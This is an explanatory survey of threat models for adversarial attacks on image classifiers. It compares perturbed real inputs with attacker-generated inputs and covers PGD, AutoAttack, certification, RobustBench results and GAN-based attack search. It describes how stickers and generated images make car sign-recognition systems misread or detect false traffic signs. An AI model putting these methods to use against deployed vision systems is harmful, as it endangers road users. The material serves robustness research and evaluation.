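# Threat Models for Adversarial Robustness: Perturbed Real Inputs and Attacker-Generated Inputs

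## What an attacker may do to a model's input

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "stop sign" or "speed limit sign" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. In a photograph, the changes that caused the mistake could be too small for a person to notice.

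Nobody can test a model against every conceivable attacker, so an evaluation has to specify what the attacker may submit. The main choice is whether the attacker must alter an existing input or may create a new one. For example, an attacker can put stickers on a stop sign at a junction so that a passing car's camera system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Or the attacker can replace the sign with a new one designed to fool the camera system, perhaps smaller and in a different typeface. People recognise both as stop signs, but only the stickered one is an altered version of a sign that the system classified correctly before.

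### Classifiers, test error and the oracle

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x). *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a study of attacks on road-sign recognition, describes the usual way to train one. Developers collect labelled examples from a probability distribution, called the data distribution, and adjust the function's parameters until its loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) is as low as they can get on those examples. For road signs, the data distribution covers photographs of traffic signs.

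Developers also keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong, called the test error. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the study behind the sticker example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built a classifier for 17 common American signs that labelled 91 percent of its test photographs correctly, a test error of 9 percent. That figure estimates how often the classifier will err on new photographs from the same distribution. It does not apply to images from anywhere else, but f labels those too, even if they show a company logo or plain static. Sitawarin and colleagues exploited this by altering logos and custom-made signs so that a sign classifier classified them as real traffic signs of the attacker's choosing.

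Deciding whether a classifier has made an error requires a correct answer to compare against. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) calls the source of correct answers the oracle, written o, which in practice is human judgement. For a test set, the labels already exist. For new images, Song and colleagues asked five paid online workers to label each one and took the majority vote. On ordinary handwritten digits, the vote matched the known label 99.6 percent of the time. Workers could also press "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class, because the oracle's domain, O, contains only images that people can label. If an image is so distorted that the workers reject it, it lies outside O, and no answer from the classifier counts as an error.

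### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's stored parameters.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker does not but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that a method's security should not depend on keeping the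 method secret.

The action space is the set of inputs an attacker is allowed to submit. The most studied action space is the norm ball, in which the attacker receives a real input x′ and may submit any x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change in the raw pixel values, and ε is the budget. Researchers use several norms, including ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single value), ℓ2 (straight-line distance) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed). *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the field's progress, gives an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 3 percent of a pixel's full range, as an example of the classic setting. The evaluator reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker's best allowed change.

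### Five action spaces

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against perturbations confined to a norm ball, many of them citing security as the reason. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) asked which real attacker would be limited to such perturbations. It defined five action spaces, ordered roughly from most to least restrictive, and looked for a plausible case of each.

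- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a real input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. One proposed example is a driver who alters a licence plate so subtly that the police see nothing odd while a traffic camera misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues were not persuaded, because the driver could more easily use a clear spray that spoils the photograph, and they found no other compelling case either.
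- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker again receives a real input but may change it as visibly as he likes, provided the content survives. Somebody who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get that match past a copyright filter. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen is fine, because the viewers will put up with it.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may submit anything that would strike a person as real. A television advertisement might carry a hidden command for the voice assistant in the living room, with people present who must not notice.
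- Content-constrained input. The attacker may submit anything that carries a given payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run, but neither has to resemble any earlier message or program.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone, with nobody watching, is in this position.

Whether the attacker can choose his starting point, the real input he modifies, matters at least as much as the limits on visibility in this list. In both perturbation spaces, he must start from a random draw from the data distribution. In the other three, he can start from any input or from nothing. Gilmer and colleagues point to the same distinction in older work on spam, between a spammer who must get one particular message through the filter and one who can succeed with any message.

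Robust accuracy is an average over the data distribution, so it describes the prospects of an attacker who is assigned a random input much better than those of an attacker who can choose one. If a filter has a robust accuracy of 90 percent, an attacker with one randomly assigned message fails nine times in ten, but an attacker who can choose the message will look for one among the 10 percent that get past the filter, and may need only one success.

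The norm ball does not exactly match any of the five. It is closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, since a small enough change in pixel values is invisible. But a hardly visible change can still be large under any of these norms, as Gilmer and colleagues say is the case when most images are shifted sideways by one pixel.

Putting stickers on the stop sign at a given junction is a content-preserving perturbation, because the attacker has to start from that sign and anyone can see the stickers. A stop sign that the attacker manufactures is a content-constrained input, because it has to be a stop sign but need not copy a particular one. A roadside poster that people see as an advertisement but a car's vision model classifies as a stop sign would be a non-suspicious input.

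Only some of this has been done outside the laboratory. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions in the stationary test and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifier themselves and cropped the images by hand. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four commercial car models using printed attacks from the research literature, and 28 of their 30 test combinations had no effect. They suspect one cause is that commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until the car has passed. An attack that hides a sign must then work throughout the approach, while one that plants a false sign has to work only once. Attacks that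 plant signs have fared better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures resembling logos or graffiti, and the systems of two production car brands detected them as traffic signs in 97 percent of tests.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Song and colleagues gave the two traditions formal definitions. Let T be a set of real test images that people can label, and fix a norm and a budget ε. The perturbation-based adversarial examples form the set

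An attacker who perturbs real inputs starts with an input x′ from a test set T that the model f classifies correctly, and changes it by at most ε, measured in a chosen norm, to produce x. The attack succeeds if x has the same true label as x′ but f misclassifies it. If o gives the true label of each input in its domain O, the set of inputs that succeed is P = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

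The chain at the end states three conditions: the classifier labels the original x′ correctly, the altered image x has the same true label as x′, and the classifier gets x wrong. Eykholt and colleagues applied the first condition in their road tests, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier had correctly labeled the clean sign from the same distance and angle. Otherwise, they might have attributed to the stickers a mistake that the classifier would have made anyway.

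The unrestricted adversarial examples form the set

U = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Here there is no original, no norm and no budget. It is enough that people label the image one way and the classifier another.

Every member of P is a member of U, because an image in P must lie in O and satisfy o(x) ≠ f(x), and these are the only conditions for U. The inclusion is strict if the classifier misclassifies even one image in O that is farther than ε from every test image it gets right. A classifier with no unrestricted adversarial examples would therefore have no perturbation-based ones, for any norm and any budget, but a classifier with an empty P could still have a very large U. Whether training that shrinks P also shrinks U in practice is an empirical question.

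A photograph of the manufactured stop sign belongs to U if the classifier misreads it. It does not belong to P unless some correctly classified test photograph matches it almost pixel for pixel. What counts as a perturbation depends heavily on the norm, even for the stickered sign, which is the standard example. A white sticker on red paint changes some colour values by most of their range, far beyond an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the stickered sign is also outside P under that norm. It can belong to P under ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels and ignores how much they changed. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about this attack.

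U also contains mistakes that no attacker caused, since any unmodified test photograph that the classifier mislabels satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x). Gilmer and colleagues call the corresponding strategy the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will mislabel the input. Images outside O belong to neither set. The graffiti that a car classifies as a stop sign doesn't look like a sign to a person, so it counts as an error under these definitions only if "not a sign" is one of the labels.

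### How a generator turns random numbers into images

An attacker who wants new images that people will accept as stop signs can use a generator. A generator is a model that turns random numbers, called its latent code, into new data, often with a class label as an additional input. Most work on images uses one of two generator designs.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator G computes an image G(z) from a latent code z in a single pass. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the real data. Training alternates between updating D to better distinguish real images from generated ones and updating G to make D do worse. G is trained to minimise, and D to maximise, the average of log D(x)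 over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes. In the ideal case, the generated images end up following the data distribution exactly, but this is not guaranteed for real networks. After training, G generates images without D, and the same code always gives the same image. In the paper's experiments, moving along a straight line between two codes gradually turned one handwritten digit into another.

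A diffusion model generates an image in many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a forward process, which gradually mixes noise into a real image until only noise is left, and a reverse process, which turns noise back into data. The model learns only the reverse process. To generate a new image, it starts from pure random noise and runs that process to the end. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The stochastic version adds fresh randomness along the way, so one starting point can lead to many images. The deterministic version solves a differential equation with no added randomness, so each starting noise leads to one image (*Autoregressive Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, 2025). In the deterministic version, the starting noise is a latent code in the same sense as a GAN's z. Text-to-image systems, such as the one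 Ma and colleagues used, add a written prompt that steers the process.

An attacker who has a generator can search over codes instead of pixels. The generator produces an image g(z, y) from a code z and a label y. If it were ideal, its outputs would be exactly the images in O, each with its intended label, and the unrestricted adversarial examples would be exactly the images g(z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Song and colleagues ran a search of this kind with a GAN and had their online workers check the labels, since no actual generator is ideal. They also observed that the older perturbation attack is a special case, in which the "generator" looks up the z-th image in the test set and the attacker may add a little noise.

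Researchers disagree about which action space a robustness evaluation should grant the attacker. The attacker could be restricted to making a limited change to a real input, or allowed to submit any input that people label clearly. Current practice varies. NIST still describes attacks on deployed classifiers as modifications of test samples into similar ones, while Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who attack language models almost always leave the input unbounded.

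The other question is whether a generated image of a stop sign is real data, as a photograph of a sign at a junction is, if the generator's training has converged. Convergence here means that the generator's outputs follow the data distribution, which is a much stronger claim than that training has stopped improving them. Even then, the generated image might be a different kind of input from the photograph.

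## The case for evaluating with perturbed real inputs

Few researchers who test classifiers with perturbed real inputs believe that attackers limit themselves to perturbations within a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited but recommend working on it because its precise definition helps researchers build defences in a principled way. They also expect that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although passing the test does not make a model secure.

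Besides testing security, attacks can find failures that random testing would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of distinguishing it from one that never fails. An attack searches for the failure directly, and if a strong attack finds none, random inputs are unlikely to cause one.

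### One label for a whole ball of images

A person has to label each new image, as online workers did for Song and colleagues. An evaluator who changes a labelled photograph only slightly can skip this step by assuming that the change doesn't alter the true class. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a mechanism for "label propagation", which applies a known label to every nearby image.

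With perturbed real inputs, one human label can cover a very large number of images. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this research, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 in either direction, which gives it up to 17 possible levels. One label therefore covers as many as 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

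The assumption that a perturbed input keeps its true label is reasonable only for small budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who could change every pixel value by more than half its range could turn any photograph into uniform grey. Evaluators therefore use budgets at which the true label should stay the same, though even a small perturbation can occasionally change what an image shows.

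The argument about stronger attackers follows from the definitions, since every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one. The inference is weaker for attackers who cannot set pixel values directly. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot make arbitrary tiny changes to the camera's image, so a classifier with errors inside the norm ball might still withstand the attack.

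### Searching the ball for mistakes

The quantity that this kind of evaluation tries to measure is the adversarial risk. Let x′ be a real image with label y, drawn from the data distribution, and let L(f, x, y) be the loss of the classifier f on image x. Then

R(f) = E over (x′, y) of [ max over x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε of L(f, x, y) ].

For each real image, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the classifier's loss the most, and E averages these losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

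*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) treats evaluation on perturbed real inputs as a substitute for finding the worst-case loss, the highest loss on any input that could occur. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss, because that would require searching the whole input space and knowing the correct label everywhere in it, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Searching only near labelled images removes both difficulties. The paper limits the attacker to inputs that could occur, so the adversarial risk can never exceed the worst-case loss. A high adversarial risk therefore proves that the worst-case loss is high, but the worst-case loss can still be high when the adversarial risk is low.

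Even the smaller search is hard, and finding the exact maximum in a norm ball is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently) for networks with a single layer. In practice evaluators look for a good enough answer, most often with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite its name, the attack climbs: it changes the image so that the loss goes up. Each step computes

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f, x_t, y)) ),

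where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack goes as follows.

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original photograph.
2. Compute the gradient. For each of the 3,072 values, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that increases the loss.
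4. Project: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the classifier gets the result wrong.

If a pixel's original value is 120 and the budget is 8 levels, its perturbed value must end up between 112 and 128. With a random start at 125 and a step of 2, two positive gradients in a row move the value to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

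Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for training. They looked for parameters that minimise the adversarial risk, so the attacker's maximisation sits inside the developer's minimisation. In practice, they replaced each training image with an attacked version and updated the network as usual. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of size 2, the resulting network classified 87.3 percent of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8 percent after a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2 percent on unmodified images.

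PGD might stop at a minor peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. It reached many peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

### Why measured scores kept falling

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can prove that a classifier makes a mistake in the ball but cannot prove that it makes none. If PGD breaks 40 of 100 test images, the true robust accuracy is at most 60 percent, and a better attack may lower that bound.

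In the early years the bounds were often very loose. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defences that later work found weaker than originally reported. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a defence that cleans images with a denoising network before classification. It had appeared to correctly classify 75 percent of attacked photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, but the figure fell to zero against a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity", because the model still makes the mistakes but its design keeps a particular attack from finding them.

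Attacks usually miss adversarial examples because of a problem with the gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains one way the gradient can vanish. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of its answers. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, an improved PGD with the standard loss left 79.67 percent of test images correctly classified, while the paper's full set of attacks left 40.22 percent.

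That set is AutoAttack, which has become the standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

- The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so that nobody has to choose a step size.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss: the gap between the correct class's score and its best rival's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves this ratio unchanged.
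- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake.
- The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4 percent to zero.

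The collapses were uneven, however. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 models that did best at 8/255 lost less than 5 points, and a model by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent. Adversarially trained models were mostly as robust as their developers had reported, within a few points, while many other defences provided little or no robustness. These results also lend some support to the conjecture about PGD, since PGD was a reasonable test of adversarially trained networks, though a bad one for defences that obscure the gradient.

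Gilmer and colleagues were troubled that a whole literature relied on a number that later work so often overturned. Defenders of the method can reply that these corrections were possible because the claims were so specific. Anyone who receives a supposed adversarial example can verify it in seconds by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier. Some errors can also be detected from a paper's own results. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a paper reports better results against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This shows that the stronger attack did not work properly, because the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one.

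New attacks still find model errors that older attacks miss, especially outside the two most studied norms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Across the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 points that an established attack missed, while the established attack broke 263 that the new one missed, so neither attack alone gives a nearly exact robustness score.

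### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that, for a given input, no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer.

The proof is short for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, w·x + b, and a photograph scores 2. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, by shifting every value by ε against the sign of its weight. If that sum is 40 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by at most about 1.25. It stays above 0.7, so no attack within this limit can change the classifier's answer.

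Certifying a neural network requires an approximation, so certification methods replace the attacker's problem with one that is easier to solve and overstates the attacker's power. For example, a method can calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take as the input moves within the ball. If the correct class still wins at the worst end of these ranges, no attack within the ball can succeed. Otherwise, the image may or may not have an adversarial example, because the ranges can include combinations of values that no input in the ball produces. Uesato and colleagues describe training methods that make the easier problem match the original more closely, so that more images get a certificate.

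The share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein attacked a model with a proven lower bound of 93.32 percent and got its accuracy down to 93.96 percent, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

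A certificate covers one input, one norm and one budget. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a classifier can be provably stable in labelling a frog as a lorry. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that certified defences often make the classifier much slower to run, or do worse against actual attacks than adversarial training does.

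### RobustBench and the best scores

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to make results comparable, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. It flags results that may be unreliable, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks. Another attack lowered the score of the leading CIFAR-10 model of 2021 only from 66.58 to 66.56 percent, which suggests that the upper bound was hard to lower for this type of model.

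In July 2026 the top entries were still from 2024. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) added an operation to the best adversarially trained networks to suppress small deviations of internal features from their average. Perturbations depend on these deviations more than ordinary classification does. On CIFAR-10, this raised the record from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the top entries with the best models trained without adversarial training.

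| Test | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

More recent work has improved the training of smaller networks without beating these records. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached at best 72.03 percent on CIFAR-10, with a network also trained on 50 million generated images, and 56.42 percent on ImageNet.

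Under the same attack and budget, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 44 percent for a model by Mądry and colleagues to about 75 percent for the best model. This is real progress, but the best model still misclassifies about one image in four when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 3 percent of its range. It misclassifies about 6 percent of the test set without any attack, and perturbations account for the other 18 percent or so. Rando and colleagues call progress slow even on this "toy" problem, which could be a reason to stop working on it or a reason to doubt that anyone can yet solve a harder version.

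The table also shows that the leading robust CIFAR-10 model makes around 13 times as many mistakes on unmodified photographs as the best ordinary model. Gilmer and colleagues object that this makes the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs, more likely to succeed. Whether robustness is worth the extra mistakes depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time, and a model trained with PGD was never the best choice.

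### What the norm ball leaves out

The bigger complaint is that distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what people see. The largest change the CIFAR-10 ball permits, measured by Euclidean distance, moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 and has size √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

In a photograph of a dark wall against a bright sky, with pixel values of 40 and 200 and a straight vertical edge between them, a sideways shift of one pixel turns one column of 32 pixels from dark to bright, or the reverse. Most people would not notice the shift, but it changes 96 values (32 pixels in three colour channels) by 160 levels each, which is 20 times the ℓ∞ budget. The shifted photograph is at a Euclidean distance of √96 × 160/255 ≈ 6.1 from the original, about three and a half times as far as the farthest corner of the ℓ∞ ball.

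A larger perturbation budget does not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that two images can be the same Euclidean distance from a photograph even if one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. A ball large enough to contain the shifted wall would also contain many images that nobody would mistake for the original. Mądry and colleagues themselves recognised this weakness and named better measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research.

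Evaluating with perturbed real inputs matters most for attackers who start from a specific real input, such as pay-per-view pirates or anyone who must get a given stop sign misread. Gilmer and colleagues add the case of someone who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person on a social network that filters such material. The pictures must still clearly show the victim, but the changes can be as obvious as the attacker likes.

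These cases support the assumption that the attacker must start from a particular real input, whose label carries over to whatever he makes of it, but not the limit on how much each pixel can change. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much robustness can depend on that limit. They tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood PGD on more than 89 percent of digits when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits legible, robust accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the network in a median of six tries, and this attack required no knowledge of the network.

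### Allowing other kinds of change

One response still starts from a real input but replaces the norm ball with a more sensible set of changes. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and mention several alternatives. The simplest are spatial changes, where the attacker may rotate, shift or smoothly bend the photograph. Others let the attacker change hue and saturation, which can alter pixel values greatly while the image still looks natural. The attacker searches over a few angles or colour settings instead of thousands of separate pixel values, and the changed image keeps the original's label.

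A more general approach is to measure distance better. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed a ball based on LPIPS, a distance that compares how two images activate the inner layers of a trained neural network. These activations follow human judgements of similarity more closely than raw pixel values do, so one budget can cover slight shifts, recolourings and noise together. However, the projection step in PGD, which is a one-line calculation for an ℓ∞ or Euclidean ball, requires a separate search for an LPIPS ball. Whether a perturbed image keeps its label also depends on the network that measures the distance, which might have blind spots that an attacker could exploit.

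Eric Wong and Zico Kolter learned the set of allowed changes from examples instead of defining it with a rule about pixels. They trained a generator on pairs of images that show the kind of change that matters, such as the same scene under two different lights. The generator takes a real photograph and a latent code and returns an altered version of the photograph. The attacker may choose any code within a fixed distance of zero. The evaluation is only as good as the generator's imitation of the real changes.

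Wider sets of perturbations involve trade-offs, because robustness to one kind of change can interfere with robustness to another. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared methods of training against several attacks at once on CIFAR-100. One method kept 25.5 percent robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9 percent against a colour attack. Another kept 4.7 percent against the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3 percent against the colour attack. The paper's own method, which predicts the type of attack and processes the image accordingly, reached 13.6 percent against the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4 percent against the colour attack.

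Xie and colleagues trace the conflict to the gradient g of the loss. To withstand small changes in every direction, a classifier must have a short g. But g cannot be zero, because the classifier must still respond to some direction u that distinguishes the classes, say g·u ≥ C. With Euclidean distance, the shortest such gradient has length C/‖u‖. If the classifier must also ignore colour, g has to be perpendicular to every direction in which colours shift, so only the part of u perpendicular to those directions contributes to g·u. If that part has length d, the shortest gradient has length C/d. When u is at 45 degrees to the colour directions, this is about 1.4 times as long as before, and small perturbations can raise the loss 1.4 times as fast.

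As an evaluator allows more kinds of change, the attacker comes closer to making their own images. In Wong and Kolter's method, the attacker uses a generator that takes a real photograph and a code, so its output is still a version of that photograph and keeps its label. The generator that Song and colleagues used takes only a code and a class name, so its output has no source photograph from which to take a label.

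## The case for letting the attacker supply any input

The argument for no longer requiring a source photograph and its label is based on how attackers behave. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker whose input must be indistinguishable from a given original. They acknowledge that a subtler change would often help, because the attacker could deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone noticed, but the attacks they examined did not depend on subtlety. An attacker who cannot find an invisible change that works can make a visible one or start from a different input.

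Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Malware writers have even more freedom, because they write the whole program. Some defence papers assume the attacker takes a random malicious program from the training data and changes a few of its features. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, since malware writers already produce viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. Spammers who hide their text in a picture make the whole picture, so there is no original to compare it with.

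Gilmer and colleagues also describe a group of people who are banned from a building and need to get any one member inside. Cameras scan for their faces, and guards who do not know them check that everyone who enters looks normal. The group can choose who goes in and which disguise to wear. Nobody compares the disguised face with the undisguised one, so the distance between the two does not affect security.

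The same reasoning also counts against elaborate generated attacks, because anyone who can knock over a stop sign has little need to make a deceptive one. It supports letting the attacker choose the easiest option from a large action space, but it gives no reason to expect attackers to use generative models. Evaluators have more use for a generator than attackers do, because testing a classifier on such a large space requires some way to find images that people would still label correctly.

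### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, whose generator g(z, y) takes a latent code z and a class label y. The auxiliary classifier c learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and that c assigns to the requested class. After training, the generator stays fixed and the attacker searches for latent codes.

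Suppose the attacker wants an image that people see as a 3 and the classifier f labels as an 8. The source class is then 3 and the target class is 8. The attack looks for a code z that minimises

L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2,

where λ1 and λ2 set the weight of the last two terms.

- L0 = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)) measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake. Here f(y | x) is the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class y, so L0 falls as f becomes more confident that the generated 3 is an 8.
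- L1 = (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0) keeps the search near its random starting code z⁰, which consists of m numbers. The term is zero as long as each number stays within ε of its starting value, and grows beyond that. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image.
- L2 = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)) penalises images that the auxiliary classifier does not recognise as a 3. This helps only if c and f tend to make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed.

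The search draws a random code and adjusts it by gradient descent for between 100 and 500 steps. If f gives the resulting image the target label, the attacker keeps it; otherwise the search restarts from a new code. For an untargeted attack, L0 rewards confidence in any wrong class. Song and colleagues set λ2 to zero in all their attacks on handwritten digits, so the auxiliary classifier played no part in the search and only the generator's training kept the images looking like the intended digit.

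A variant of the attack also adds a little noise to the generated image. The final image is g(z, y) + ε_attack·tanh(τ), where τ contains one number for each pixel value. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes each value by at most ε_attack. The attacker adjusts z and τ together.

This variant becomes an ordinary perturbation attack if test images replace the generator's output, λ1 goes to infinity and λ2 is zero. The attacker can then adjust only the noise, and the objective is similar to PGD's.

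Song and colleagues explain why the search succeeds with an argument that others had made about pixels. If the classifier's score is roughly a linear function of the code, many small changes to the code add up, just as small pixel changes do for a linear classifier. If the code has 100 numbers, the weights have an average size of 1 and ε is 0.1, the score can change by 10 even though no number moves by more than 0.1. They attribute both kinds of attack to covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same.

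The explanation assumes that a slightly different code still produces a 3. Song and colleagues supported this with a bound for linear functions with random, independent weights. It suggests that a small change to the input moves each output less when there are few inputs and many outputs. A generator fits that description because it turns a short code into a large image, whereas a classifier turns a large image into a few scores. So if f disagrees with the label given to the generator, f is more likely to be the one that is wrong. Song and colleagues believed that something similar holds for neural networks but did not prove it, so they still needed people to check the images.

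### What a success rate of 88.8 percent measures

The experiments used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier had to label female or male). Song and colleagues chose these datasets because online workers could label them less ambiguously than datasets such as CIFAR-10. They trained the generators on all the images, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker can collect a lot of data. They trained the classifiers on the training images only. Five workers voted on each attack image, and all five agreed on about half of the images.

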